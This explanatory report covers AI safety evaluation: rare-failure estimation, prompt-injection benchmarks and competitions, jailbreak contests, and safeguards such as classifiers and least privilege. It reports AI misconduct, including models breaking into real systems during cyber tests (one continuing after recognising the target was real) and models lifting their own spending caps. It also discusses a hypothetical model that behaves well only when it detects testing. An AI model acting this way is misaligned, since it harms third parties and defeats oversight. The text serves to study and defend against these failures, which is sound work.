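The second condition can easily fail. Suppose 1 request in 50,000 mentions a disused chemical that the model confuses with chlorine. A test of 1,000 requests has a 2% chance of including one, while a million real requests would include about 20. If the test missed them, the fitted line would describe only the other requests, and the forecast could be far too low. The same paper found that even on natural prompts, the highest scores in deployment could lie above the fitted line.

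Checking the shape of the tail first is hard because the estimate depends on a few extreme points, and a different sample might contain different ones. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) distinguishes heavy tails, exponential tails and tails with an upper bound, and warns that estimates of the shape from model scores can be misleading.

How far the forecast extrapolates also matters. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the sample. Going from 1,000 test questions to the waterworks' 10 million decisions a year is a 10,000-fold jump, so the operators would be relying on the line beyond the range tested in that study.

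### Estimating the probability of a rare output

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied failures that come from rare inputs. They compared two approaches, importance sampling and activation extrapolation.

Importance sampling draws inputs from a new distribution in which failures are more common, then corrects for the change. If an input x has probability p(x) in ordinary use and q(x) in the new distribution, the estimate is

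the average of p(x)/q(x) over all the inputs drawn, counting zero for each input that does not fail.

Suppose failing inputs occur once in a million uses, and the new distribution makes each of them 10,000 times more common. An evaluator who draws 10,000 inputs will see about 100 failures. Each counts as 1/10,000 of a failure, so the total is 0.01. Dividing by the 10,000 draws gives the correct rate of 1 in a million. A sample of 10,000 ordinary inputs would probably have contained no failures.

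Wu and Hilton built the new distribution in two ways. The first method raises the probability of each token separately, according to how much that token pushes the model towards the rare output. The second takes a guided random walk through whole inputs, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Activation extrapolation estimates how often a rare failure occurs without having to find an input that causes it. It records the model's internal state just before the output for many ordinary inputs and splits each state into two parts. Then it combines every first part with every second part and counts how many combinations would produce the rare output. With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states. If the failure requires two unusual conditions at once, and each occurred in a different input, a combined state can contain both.

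The researchers tried these methods on three very small models, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of artificial text. The "failure" was the model's top prediction being a particular token. They first ran about 4.3 billion random inputs to find the true probabilities, then chose tokens with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000. Each method could run the model only about 65,000 times, too few for ordinary sampling to work.

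The table shows each method's average loss. A perfect estimate scores zero, an estimate ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve fitted to the outputs | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined internal states | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, tokens separately | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
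| Importance sampling, whole inputs | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling did best, and searching whole inputs became more useful as the models grew, but the losses were still large. They would probably be larger in practice, because Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities of other tokens, which an evaluator of a real model wouldn't have. The models were also tiny, and a harmful plan takes far more than one token.

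Importance sampling fails if the search can't find any failing inputs. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input into a random-looking code. Finding an input that produces a chosen code is infeasible, but we can estimate how likely that code is by treating the codes as random. Such cases are the main argument for methods that don't depend on a search. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that there are too many possible inputs for a search to establish that a model will never behave catastrophically.

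Recombining internal states relies on the assumption that the two parts vary independently, which is a weakness of the method. Using many more samples improved it only up to a point, and it still did worse than importance sampling.

#### What researchers added in 2026

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) found that the two approaches tend to err in opposite directions. It reports that importance sampling over inputs often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, while extrapolating from internal states mainly overestimates it. The zero estimates are more dangerous because a reader could conclude that the model is safe when the search only failed to find a trigger.

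A search that finds only some of the failures causes a similar problem. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) explains that if the new distribution rarely produces a type of failure that is fairly important in the original, the few examples that appear receive enormous weights. The estimate will then usually be too low and occasionally far too high.

Angell and colleagues applied importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. They drew answers from a deliberately less safe version of each model and corrected for the difference. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. It requires access to the model's parameters, so an outside evaluator can't use it on a closed model.

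Their estimates also depend heavily on wording, so an estimate for one user's wording is a poor guide to the next user's. Another language model wrote 25 rephrasings of a request about belittling people, none intended as a jailbreak. Phi-4's estimated probability of a harmful answer rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst version. The first figure is far too low to check with 10,000 ordinary answers, but the second is high enough to matter to a service with millions of users.

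Angell and colleagues also forecast the risk on unseen queries accurately, but the task was fairly easy. They divided the rephrased requests at random, so nearly every unseen query closely resembled one in the test set, and the unseen set was little more than twice the size of the test set.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) use the original model rather than the less safe version. They have it begin many answers, then repeatedly shift the remaining effort towards those that look most likely to turn harmful. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) concentrates on questions where a model is prone to fail, to distinguish a model that fails 1,000 times in a million from one that fails ten times. These two models would look almost identical on a benchmark of a few hundred questions.

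*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to estimate how often rare failures occur in closed models. The researchers send a set of prompts, keep those that draw the most severe responses, create new prompts that draw responses at least as severe, and repeat. If four rounds each keep a tenth of the prompts, and a fifth of the final set draws responses above the danger threshold, the estimated failure rate is 0.1⁴ × 0.2, or 1 in 50,000. The method can work with as few as 200 evaluations, and the researchers ran it on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

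Eshra and colleagues tested those two models for excessively long output, which costs money but seldom hurts anyone. They also generated the prompts with a mathematical procedure instead of collecting them from users. They therefore present the probabilities as a way to compare models under fixed conditions, not as estimates of how often users will see the behaviour.

### When the test doesn't resemble real use

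An evaluator can make the inputs more realistic by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) removes identifying details from past conversations, has the new model write the next reply, and checks the result. The developer can then publish a forecast of the failure rate before release and compare it with the rate observed afterwards, which few other safety tests allow.

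Replaying old conversations works less well for models that take actions, because the files and accounts involved may have changed since. Eshra and colleagues add that this kind of simulation loses precision when failures are very rare. Old conversations also can't contain requests from an attacker who adapts to the new model.

The problem is more serious if the model can detect that it is being tested. Wu and Hilton discuss a model that looks for clues about its situation and behaves well only during training or testing. Suppose a model fails on 1 in 1,000 real decisions but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99% of the trials. Its failure rate in the test is 1 in 100,000, so it has about a 74% chance of passing all 30,000 trials. The rule of three would then put the failure rate below 1 in 10,000, a tenth of the real rate. Running more trials of the same kind would make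 the evaluator more confident without correcting the error.

Wu and Hilton suggest testing on a range of inputs broad enough to include at least a few that match any real situation, then using rare-event methods to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. This would require defining a catastrophe strictly enough that the model couldn't cause one by accident. Wu and Hilton did not test this idea. As a more immediate precaution, evaluators can replay real conversations, which contain fewer signs of a test than invented ones, and check whether adding or removing such signs changes the model's behavior.

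### Situations nobody put in the test

All these methods estimate how often a model fails on inputs that the evaluator has described. If the waterworks' model misreads one ordinary chlorine reading in a million, a large enough sample will reveal the error. But if a supplier starts reporting chlorine in different units, a billion more readings in the old units won't show how the model handles the new ones. To test for this, the evaluator has to think of the change or learn about it from somebody else.

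To build a stress scenario, an evaluator starts with a harm, such as the model poisoning the town, and works out what could lead to it. For example, a sensor might report the wrong units on a night when the usual engineer is away. The evaluator then runs that situation many times. If the model orders a dangerous dose in 3 of 50 runs, it fails about 6% of the time in that situation. The test doesn't show how often the situation will occur, but the operators can fix the weakness without knowing that.

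Unusual combinations need a more systematic search, because each condition may be harmless by itself. Ten conditions that can each be present or absent, such as a flood, a broken sensor or a nearly empty tank, form 1,024 combinations. Six well-chosen tests can cover all four present-or-absent combinations of every pair of conditions, but they can still miss a failure that requires three conditions together. Each test also needs many runs.

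Incident reviews add situations that nobody on the team imagined. Public records help, including *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), an entry in the OECD's AI incident monitor. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so an evaluator should use it only to find the original account.

### The misconfigured evaluations

The original account is Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026. Anthropic had been testing how well its models could break into computers, using exercises with fictional targets. The models were told in their prompts that they were in a simulation with no internet access. But the test machines did have access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that ran the test environment. During the exercises, three models broke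 into the real systems of three organisations.

Nobody was trying to make the models misbehave. Everyone involved wrongly assumed that the test was sealed off from the world, so they never tested what would happen if it wasn't.

Test recognition went wrong here in the opposite direction from the one evaluators usually fear, because the models took real systems for part of a test. They reacted differently as evidence to the contrary appeared:

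- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target. In all four runs it eventually recognised that the system was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that ran on 15 real systems. It had considered that it might be on the real internet, but talked itself out of the idea, partly because it took the date, 2026, as proof that the environment was staged.
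- An internal research model broke into one company's application, later concluded that the target was real, and stopped.

A model that is careful only when it believes the consequences are real can therefore do harm when it wrongly believes they are not. Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing the task they had been given. That explanation fits the third incident better than the first, in which the model continued after recognising its mistake. The newest model behaved best, but Anthropic warns against drawing firm conclusions from three uncontrolled incidents.

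The evidence had existed since April. Anthropic started looking for it on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment, and found all three incidents by the next day. They involved six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. Someone who read 1,000 of the transcripts at random would have had a 96% chance of seeing none of the six.

That rate would be a poor forecast for future tests. Four of the six runs came from the same exercise, so the failures weren't independent. The rate also depended on how many exercises happened to use a real company's name. Once Anthropic knew what to look for, it could search all the runs for that problem.

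### Limiting damage without an estimate

A critic can object that nobody can estimate the probability of an unforeseen event, because an estimate requires data or at least a description of the event. Worse, an operator who sees a precise figure for the foreseen failures may conclude that the total risk is equally small.

The objection is correct about the probability, but an operator can limit the damage without knowing that probability. The valve that limits the waterworks' dose guards only against overdoses, but it works even if nobody foresaw the cause. Similarly, a network with no route to the internet would have protected the three organisations whatever the models believed.

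Anthropic and Irregular thought they had that limit, but they had only written it in the prompt, and the network didn't enforce it. An operator therefore has to test the limit itself, which is much easier than testing the model. Before each exercise, a technician can try to reach the internet from the test machine by every available route. This takes a handful of attempts instead of billions, because an open connection stays open until somebody closes it, while a model may fail only once in a million answers. Anthropic lists such checks, along with live monitoring of the tests, among the measures that could have prevented the incidents or made them less likely.

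Monitoring matters because a limit can fail after somebody has checked it. The registry that hosted the harmful software removed it after about an hour, but the two organisations that Anthropic had reached hadn't noticed the intrusions on their own. For the waterworks, monitoring means a chlorine alarm that works independently of the model.

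## Testing systems that read outside data and take actions

An agent that pays a company's bills can fail without writing anything harmful. Its operator gives it tools, which are programs that let it read files, send messages or move money, and a stranger can try to influence it through text it will read. A test of such an agent therefore has to include text from third parties and check the agent's actions as well as its words.

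*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that a language model works directly on text and has no formal way to separate instructions from data. The operator's rules, the user's request and a supplier's invoice all reach the model as text, so it may follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in the invoice. This attack is called prompt injection. When it makes an agent take harmful actions, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, calls it "agent hijacking".

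### One test case

Suppose a village theatre asks its AI agent to pay a £120 invoice for costumes. The evaluator has planted an instruction in the invoice for AI assistants to also send £40 to a second account. Nobody at the theatre wants the £40 payment, so it is the forbidden action.

Each test case in AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark, combines a user task, an attacker's goal and a place where the attacker's text appears. The agent works in a simulated environment, such as a bank with accounts and a list of transactions. When the agent has finished, one short program checks whether the supplier received £120 and another checks whether any money reached the second account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as the judge because text that fools the agent might fool the judge too.

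| What the agent does with the planted invoice | User's task done | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Pays only the supplier | Yes | No |
| Pays the supplier and the second account | No, because of the extra payment | Yes |
| Pays only the second account | No | Yes |
| Pays nobody | No | No |

The evaluator also runs the task with a clean invoice, which gives a third score. Suppose the agent pays correctly in 90 of 100 clean runs. With the planted line, it pays only the supplier in 60 of 100 runs, sends money to the second account in 10 and pays nobody in 30. It scores 90% for tasks done, 60% for tasks done under attack and 10% for attack success per case. The last figure doesn't count the 30 runs in which nobody was paid, although an attacker trying to disrupt the theatre might want that result.

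The first version of AgentDojo paired each of its 97 user tasks with each attacker goal in the same environment, for a total of 629 cases. The banking environment had 16 tasks and 9 goals, which made 144 cases. Models from 2024 completed less than 66% of the tasks even without an attack, and attacks succeeded against the best agents in less than 25% of cases. More capable models tended to be easier to attack, perhaps because weaker models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out. An agent that seems safe for this reason could become less safe when its operator upgrades the model.

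An agent can't ignore every instruction in a document, because it needs the payment instructions in the theatre's invoice to pay the right account. AgentDyn, a newer benchmark described in *StepGuard* (2026), therefore includes helpful instructions from third parties. It also has longer tasks in shopping, programming and daily life.

The user can also be the attacker. *AgentHarm* (2024) gave agents openly malicious tasks with several steps, such as fraud, and withheld 30% of the tasks so that developers couldn't train on them. Its score depends on whether the agent can still do the work, so a jailbreak scores lower if it leaves the agent unable to complete the task.

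A model that resists instructions planted in outside data may still carry out harmful requests from its user. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model matched or beat Opus 5 on every prompt injection test reported. But when it was tested as an agent on security-related requests, without Anthropic's production safeguards, it refused malicious ones less often than any other model compared.

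### Two public competitions

A competition with prizes encourages people to invent attacks that fixed test cases don't include. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes one that Gray Swan, a company that sells AI security testing, ran in March and April 2025 with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios. They succeeded over 62,000 times, about 3.4% of attempts, and got every model to engage in every kind of forbidden behaviour.

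Counted per user session, attacks hidden in outside data succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed by the user. For forbidden actions alone, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The two types of attack had different mixes of goals, but hidden attacks succeeded more often in every category that included both types.

Many attacks also worked on models other than the one they were written for. Attacks that worked on the most resistant models tended to work on weaker ones too, and models from the same developer shared weaknesses. A single template, with only the harmful task changed, succeeded on 58% of the behaviours with Gemini 1.5 Flash and 45% with Gemini 1.5 Pro. An operator who uses a second model to check the first should therefore try the same attacks on both.

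Zou and colleagues turned 4,700 of the successful attacks into a benchmark. Attacks succeeded against most models on 20% to 60% of the behaviours with one attempt and on nearly all of them with ten. These rates are high partly because the researchers selected attacks that had already worked. By mid-2026, Anthropic had stopped reporting the benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, but new attacks still worked in the next competition.

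In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models through outside data, and 8,648 succeeded. Success rates per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes rose roughly in proportion to attempts until the end, so the participants showed no sign of running out of ideas.

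Most scenarios also required the attacker to keep the user from noticing. In one, the attack succeeded only if an agent checking for urgent emails marked a message about a contract deadline as read and left it out of its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline. An evaluator who read only the agent's final message would count this as a safe run.

Unlike most real attackers, the participants could see the conversation and knew the exact action they had to cause. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their results an upper bound on how vulnerable agents are in a single turn, but the bound holds only for attackers no more skilled or persistent than the participants. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper with people from the British institute and CAISI. The organisers hid the models' names from participants,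 which made it harder to favour one company.

Counting successful attacks can misrepresent how much a test covered. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes an experiment in which one automated tool found 7,132 working attacks on a small model and another found 4,282. The researchers retrained a version of the model on each collection, then tried three unfamiliar attacks on both versions, using 40 tasks where the original model was weak. The most successful attack hijacked the version trained on the larger collection in 19 tasks and the other version in 11. The researchers found the same pattern in three of four such comparisons and attributed it at least partly to tools rewording the same trick. Evaluators should therefore report how many different techniques a test included, as well as how many prompts.

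### One attempt and fifteen

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 uses a newer Gray Swan benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The benchmark's builders took the attacks from another competition, choosing ones that worked on several models. The last column of the table is calculated from the one-attempt rate, assuming that all scenarios are equally weak and attempts are independent.

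| Model | Attacker succeeds within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts | Within 15, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 37.6% |

Attackers were 6 to 11 times as likely to succeed with fifteen attempts as with one, which matters because a stranger can send fifteen emails almost as easily as one. The measured rates are lower than they would be if each attempt were independent, probably because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 30.4% of the time against Terra and 43.9% against Luna, the two less capable versions of GPT-5.6, so an operator can't apply Sol's result to the whole family.

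Anthropic helped build this benchmark and ran the comparison itself. It tested its own models without added safeguards and the others through public services that may have had some, so any difference in safeguards would have favoured its competitors.

Gray Swan has since published its own results in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, whose test items are private. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% of the time against Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Anthropic's models did almost as well as Google's. Gray Swan's 2.3% for Gemini and Anthropic's 2.0% for Opus 5 may come from different attacks, so they don't show which model is safer.

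Developers' own documents are hard to compare. The technology site VentureBeat found that Anthropic reported results for several kinds of task and numbers of attempts, OpenAI reported one score based on known attacks, and Google reported no score.

#### Different tasks, different weaknesses

The kind of task can matter more than the number of attempts. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attack attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without added safeguards, and a series of 200 succeeded 78.6% of the time.

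Opus 5 did far better. With extended reasoning and no added safeguards, 0.54% of attack attempts succeeded in computer use and 0.56% in coding, with 200 attempts per scenario. The failures were concentrated, as in FinVault. The attacker broke 1 of 14 computer-use scenarios and 13 of 40 coding scenarios, compared with about two thirds in each test if failures had been spread evenly. For computer use, 14 scenarios are too few to show that other weak ones are rare.

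The coding result may also overstate the model's resistance to attack. Anthropic tested Opus 5 with an attacking program trained against earlier models. An attacker who could practise on Opus 5 itself might have done better.

The best result came from browser tasks, where Opus 5 with added safeguards resisted all ten attempts on each of 129 scenarios. Without the safeguards, attackers broke 11 of the 129. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* calls the model nearly immune in Anthropic's own software. Even with the safeguards, the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 2.3% on the share of similar scenarios that attackers could break. This calculation counts scenarios rather than attempts because ten attempts on one scenario are not independent tests. The same article cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

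### Risk over a long task

An agent that reads all day gives attackers many more chances than a short test does. If each outside document has an independent 0.5% chance of hijacking the agent, the chance of at least one hijacking is 22% after 50 documents. After 200 it is

1 − 0.995^200, or about 63%.

To keep the risk over 200 documents to 1%, the operator would need a rate of about 1 in 20,000 per document.

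A published success rate can't be used directly in this formula, because it measures how often an attack works when one is present. Suppose 1 email in 1,000 carries an attack that works 3.1% of the time. The chance of a hijacking is then about 1 in 32,000 per email, or 0.6% over 200 emails. An attacker who knows the agent's address can raise that risk by sending more emails that carry attacks.

Assuming that each document's chance of hijacking the agent is independent can overstate the risk, as it can for repeated attempts on requests that aren't equally weak. If attackers target only one mailbox in 20, and each document in a targeted mailbox has a 10% chance of hijacking the agent, the average is still 0.5% per document, but only about 5% of agents will have been hijacked after 200 documents. The assumption can also overstate the risk when attacks are copies, because an agent that resists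 a planted sentence on one web page will probably resist it on most of the other 199 pages that repeat it.

Assuming that hijackings are independent can also hide danger, because one can cause another. A hijacked agent may save the attacker's instructions in a file that it reads the next day, or send them to another agent. In the theft from Grok's wallet, one model's reply served as a command to another. Dziemian and colleagues cite research on injections that spread between agents like computer worms.

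Direct evidence about long tasks is harder to find. The 2026 competition gave each agent only one turn, although the agent could use several tools during that turn. An evaluator can run the complete task many times, plant one document at a different point in each run, and count the runs in which the agent took a forbidden action at any stage. These runs would also test the formula's assumption that the agent doesn't become easier to mislead after hours of work.

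### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Training can make an agent more resistant to attack without reducing the share of ordinary tasks it completes. In the experiment that Help Net Security describes, the researchers also trained agents to check whether each action served the user's request before taking it. One of these agents completed 64.95% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.86% before the training. But attackers who kept revising their text for about 250 attempts still exploited up to 10% of the 40 known weak spots. An operator who can't accept that risk needs limits that still work after an attack on the model succeeds.

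#### Least privilege

Under least privilege, an agent has only the permissions its task requires. The theatre's agent might be allowed to read only one folder of invoices and to pay up to £200 to suppliers on an approved list. The bank's software would then reject the £40 payment because the payee isn't on the list, however convincing the planted line was. The software itself has to enforce these limits, since most of the models in one earlier test lifted their own spending caps.

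Splitting permissions between agents can help as much as removing them. Anthropic warns that injections are especially dangerous when a model can both read private data and act for the user. An agent that can read the theatre's payroll but can't send messages has no direct way to leak it. This setup is less convenient, because somebody has to approve each new supplier and carry information between agents.

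Least privilege can't prevent the misuse of a permission that the task requires. The 2026 competition deliberately used harmful actions of this kind, such as marking an important email as read. A planted line could also cause the theatre's agent to pay a genuine supplier twice. A check for duplicate invoices would stop that, but only if someone anticipated the problem and added the check.

#### Separating trusted and untrusted text

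An operator can also prevent outside text from choosing the agent's actions. In one design, the first model receives only the theatre's request and writes a plan to read the invoice, find the amount and account number, and pay if the account is on the list. A second model reads the invoice but has no tools and can return only those two values. Ordinary software carries out the plan. The planted line can't add a second payment because the plan has no step for one, but it could still change the amount paid.

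PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes two of Microsoft's methods. Spotlighting helps the model recognise untrusted text, but the model still has to treat that text with caution. FIDES controls where information can flow within the system. It aims to block injections with fixed rules instead of relying on the model's judgement, but these rules protect only the actions and data they cover.

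Strict separation works badly when the user wants the agent to follow someone else's instructions. If the theatre's manager says "do what the electrician's email asks", the agent can't write the full plan before reading the email. Testers can use AgentDyn's helpful third-party instructions to measure how many such tasks a design fails to complete.

A cruder form of separation discards any document that looks suspicious. In 2024, Debenedetti and colleagues found that a detector reduced attack success to 8%. In the more recent experiment, PromptGuard, which discards what it flags, blocked slightly more attacks of one kind than the special training did. But the agent using it completed only 16.19% of users' tasks under that attack, because the discarded documents often contained information it needed. The theatre's agent, for example, would lose the details of a real bill if it discarded an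 invoice with a planted line.

#### Confirmation before irreversible acts

A person can approve an action before the agent carries it out. If the theatre's reviewer catches 90% of hijackings, the rate of successful hijackings falls from 0.5% to 0.05% per document, and the risk of at least one in 200 documents falls from 63% to 9.5%. Both risk figures assume that hijackings are independent across documents. The theatre can plant false payments to test whether the reviewer catches 90% of them.

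The confirmation has to show the real action. The attacks in the 2026 competition succeeded partly because the agent's final message hid what it had done, and a hijacked agent could misdescribe a payment in the same way. The theatre's bank should therefore display the amount and recipient without using the agent's description.

Checking all 200 invoices at two minutes each would take the reviewer nearly seven hours. If the theatre requires approval only for payments to new recipients or above £200, and five invoices qualify, the review takes ten minutes.

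#### Testing the limits themselves

There are far fewer public measurements of permission limits and confirmation steps than of models. The closest figures in Anthropic's system card are for its strongest browser safeguards, which combine checks on incoming text with a classifier that can block dangerous actions. With Opus 4.8, these safeguards cut the attack success rate per attempt from 31.5% to 0.08%. The model alone was easy to fool in this test, and the safeguards stopped nearly all the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The figures don't show how much each safeguard contributed.

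An operator can test a permission limit without finding a working injection. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) notes that AgentDojo also runs the attackers' goals as ordinary user tasks to check that an agent can achieve them. The theatre's evaluator can likewise order the agent to send £40 to the second account. If the agent tries and the bank rejects the payment, the limit works even when an injection completely fools the model.

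The evaluator should then repeat the clean tasks with the limits switched on. If the agent now pays 82 of 100 ordinary invoices instead of 90, because the limits block eight from new suppliers, the theatre's staff must pay those eight by hand. The theatre can compare that extra work with the largest sum the agent could still send if it were fooled.

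## What safeguards add and what they cost

Nobody can list every harmful answer a model might write, so no simple rule can stop jailbreaks the way a bank can reject any payment to a payee who isn't on the theatre's list. Developers therefore combine several defences, each of which misses some attacks. Most of these defences also block some harmless requests from lawful users.

### Refusal training

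Refusal training works well against plain harmful requests, as FAR.AI found when it repeated such requests to leading models. It adds much less against jailbreaks. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) replayed a tenth of the prompts that people had written to attack a guarded version of Claude. A version with no safety training gave harmful answers to about 16% of them, and one with refusal training to about 14%. The 16% is low for a model that refuses nothing, probably because the attackers had changed many questions so much that the answers were no longer dangerous.

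The researchers also used a program to generate about 10,000 jailbreaks and kept only those that drew a harmful answer from a model without refusal training. Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave a harmful answer to 86% of them. Refusal training therefore stopped about one in seven of these otherwise successful attacks, compared with about one in eight in the replayed set. Newer models refuse more, but their refusal training still covers fewer kinds of text than they can read.

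### Adversarial training

A developer can try to fill those gaps by repeatedly finding inputs that make the model fail and training on them. In *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), the nonprofit Redwood Research tested whether this could bring failures close to zero. The task was to continue a three-sentence story with one more sentence in which no character was injured. One model proposed sentences, and a classifier discarded any it classified as describing an injury. Any injury the classifier let through counted as a catastrophe.

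The researchers trained the classifier on about 166,000 labelled passages and then attacked it in three rounds, adding the new failures to its training data each time. In the first round, contractors wrote passages describing injuries that the classifier rated as safe. In the second, GPT-3 paraphrased those passages. In the third, contractors used a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier and suggested replacements.

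After this training, contractors needed about twice as long to find a failure. The average time rose from 13 to 26 minutes with the tool and from 20 to 44 minutes without it. The training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories, where the classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages both before and after.

The system achieved that low miss rate by discarding any sentence that the classifier rated as more than about 0.2% likely to be injurious. This strict threshold also removed about a quarter of the harmless sentences. The quality of the stories hardly fell, because the model could propose another sentence, but a person whose lawful question is blocked can't replace it so easily.

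Redwood Research's *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* later judged that the work had fallen well short of its aim and that the first announcement had been too positive. A team member took about 40 minutes to write a passage in which someone clearly dies violently, and the classifier rated it 0.10% likely to be injurious. The team suspected that the classifier had partly learned to recognise the contractors' style of attack instead of injuries in general.

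Redwood left open the possibility that adversarial training can work. Its classifiers were small, the contractors wrote mostly borderline cases, and the team updated the classifier only once during the last round. But the doubled attack times come from the same kinds of attack that the classifier had trained on, so they are weak evidence of how well it would resist a different kind.

### Reasoning about rules and reading internal states

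Some developers train a model to recall its written safety rules and reason about how they apply before it answers. OpenAI calls its version deliberative alignment. An unfamiliar disguise should matter less if the model first works out what the request is for. Conley and Chang's results give some indirect support, since conversational jailbreaks succeeded about half as often against Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning on as with it off. Their test doesn't show whether Grok was reasoning about safety rules. Reasoning also takes time and computation on every request, and because the model reasons after reading the attacker's text, that text may mislead the reasoning too.

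Other methods work on a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it processes text. Short-circuiting trains the model so that internal states linked to harmful answers lead to useless output. Latent adversarial training disturbs the activations during training and teaches the model to behave well anyway. This avoids having to search for a prompt that would have the same effect. Both methods can miss harmful states that never arose in training.

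A probe reads the activations without changing them. It multiplies each number by a learned weight, adds up the results and turns the total into a harm score. For *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's researchers trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4. On a 27-billion-parameter model, such a probe would take about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier.

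The researchers tested their probe on about 7,000 conversations from earlier red teaming, and about 1.4% of the attacks got past it. It did almost as well as a separate classifier, although it flagged more harmless scientific requests. Those attacks were not designed to fool a probe, so an attacker who knows about the probe may succeed more often.

### Input and output classifiers

Sharma and colleagues built their classifiers from a "constitution", a written list of what to allow and what to block. For example, the list might allow explanations of household chemicals and block help with producing restricted ones. A language model writes many requests and answers for every entry, and other programs translate them, paraphrase them and reword them in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer uses these examples to train one classifier to check the user's request and another to check the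 answer as the model writes it. If the second classifier's score passes a threshold, the system stops the answer partway through. To cover a new danger, the developer adds it to the list and generates new examples.

On the replayed prompts, adding the input classifier cut the attack success rate per prompt from 14% to 2%, and adding the output classifier cut it to 0.5%. On the generated jailbreaks, an improved pair of classifiers cut the rate from 86% to 4.4%. The improved pair needed 23.7% more computation than the model alone. It also raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, a rise that could be due to chance.

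Anthropic also offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get an earlier prototype to answer ten forbidden questions with one jailbreak. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and none succeeded. One seemed to have won until the researchers found a software fault that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged an answer. Testing the classifier alone would not have revealed this fault. The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so few customers would have wanted it.

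According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people took part in a public contest in February 2025 to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. They needed about 50 hours each on average. Anthropic accepted one of their methods as a universal jailbreak and paid the four $55,000 in total. They had two advantages that a criminal would lack: automatic grading showed them when an answer was good enough, and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged throughout.

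#### The 2026 version

The 2025 classifiers read requests and answers separately, so they could miss an answer that looked harmless alone but was harmful in the context of the request. Cunningham and colleagues replaced them with one classifier that reads both together. It used 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive check that selects which conversations to send to it.

In the table, a serious bypass is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

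| Design | Serious bypasses | Red-team queries | Ordinary requests refused | Computing cost (old design = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| One classifier reading both sides | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
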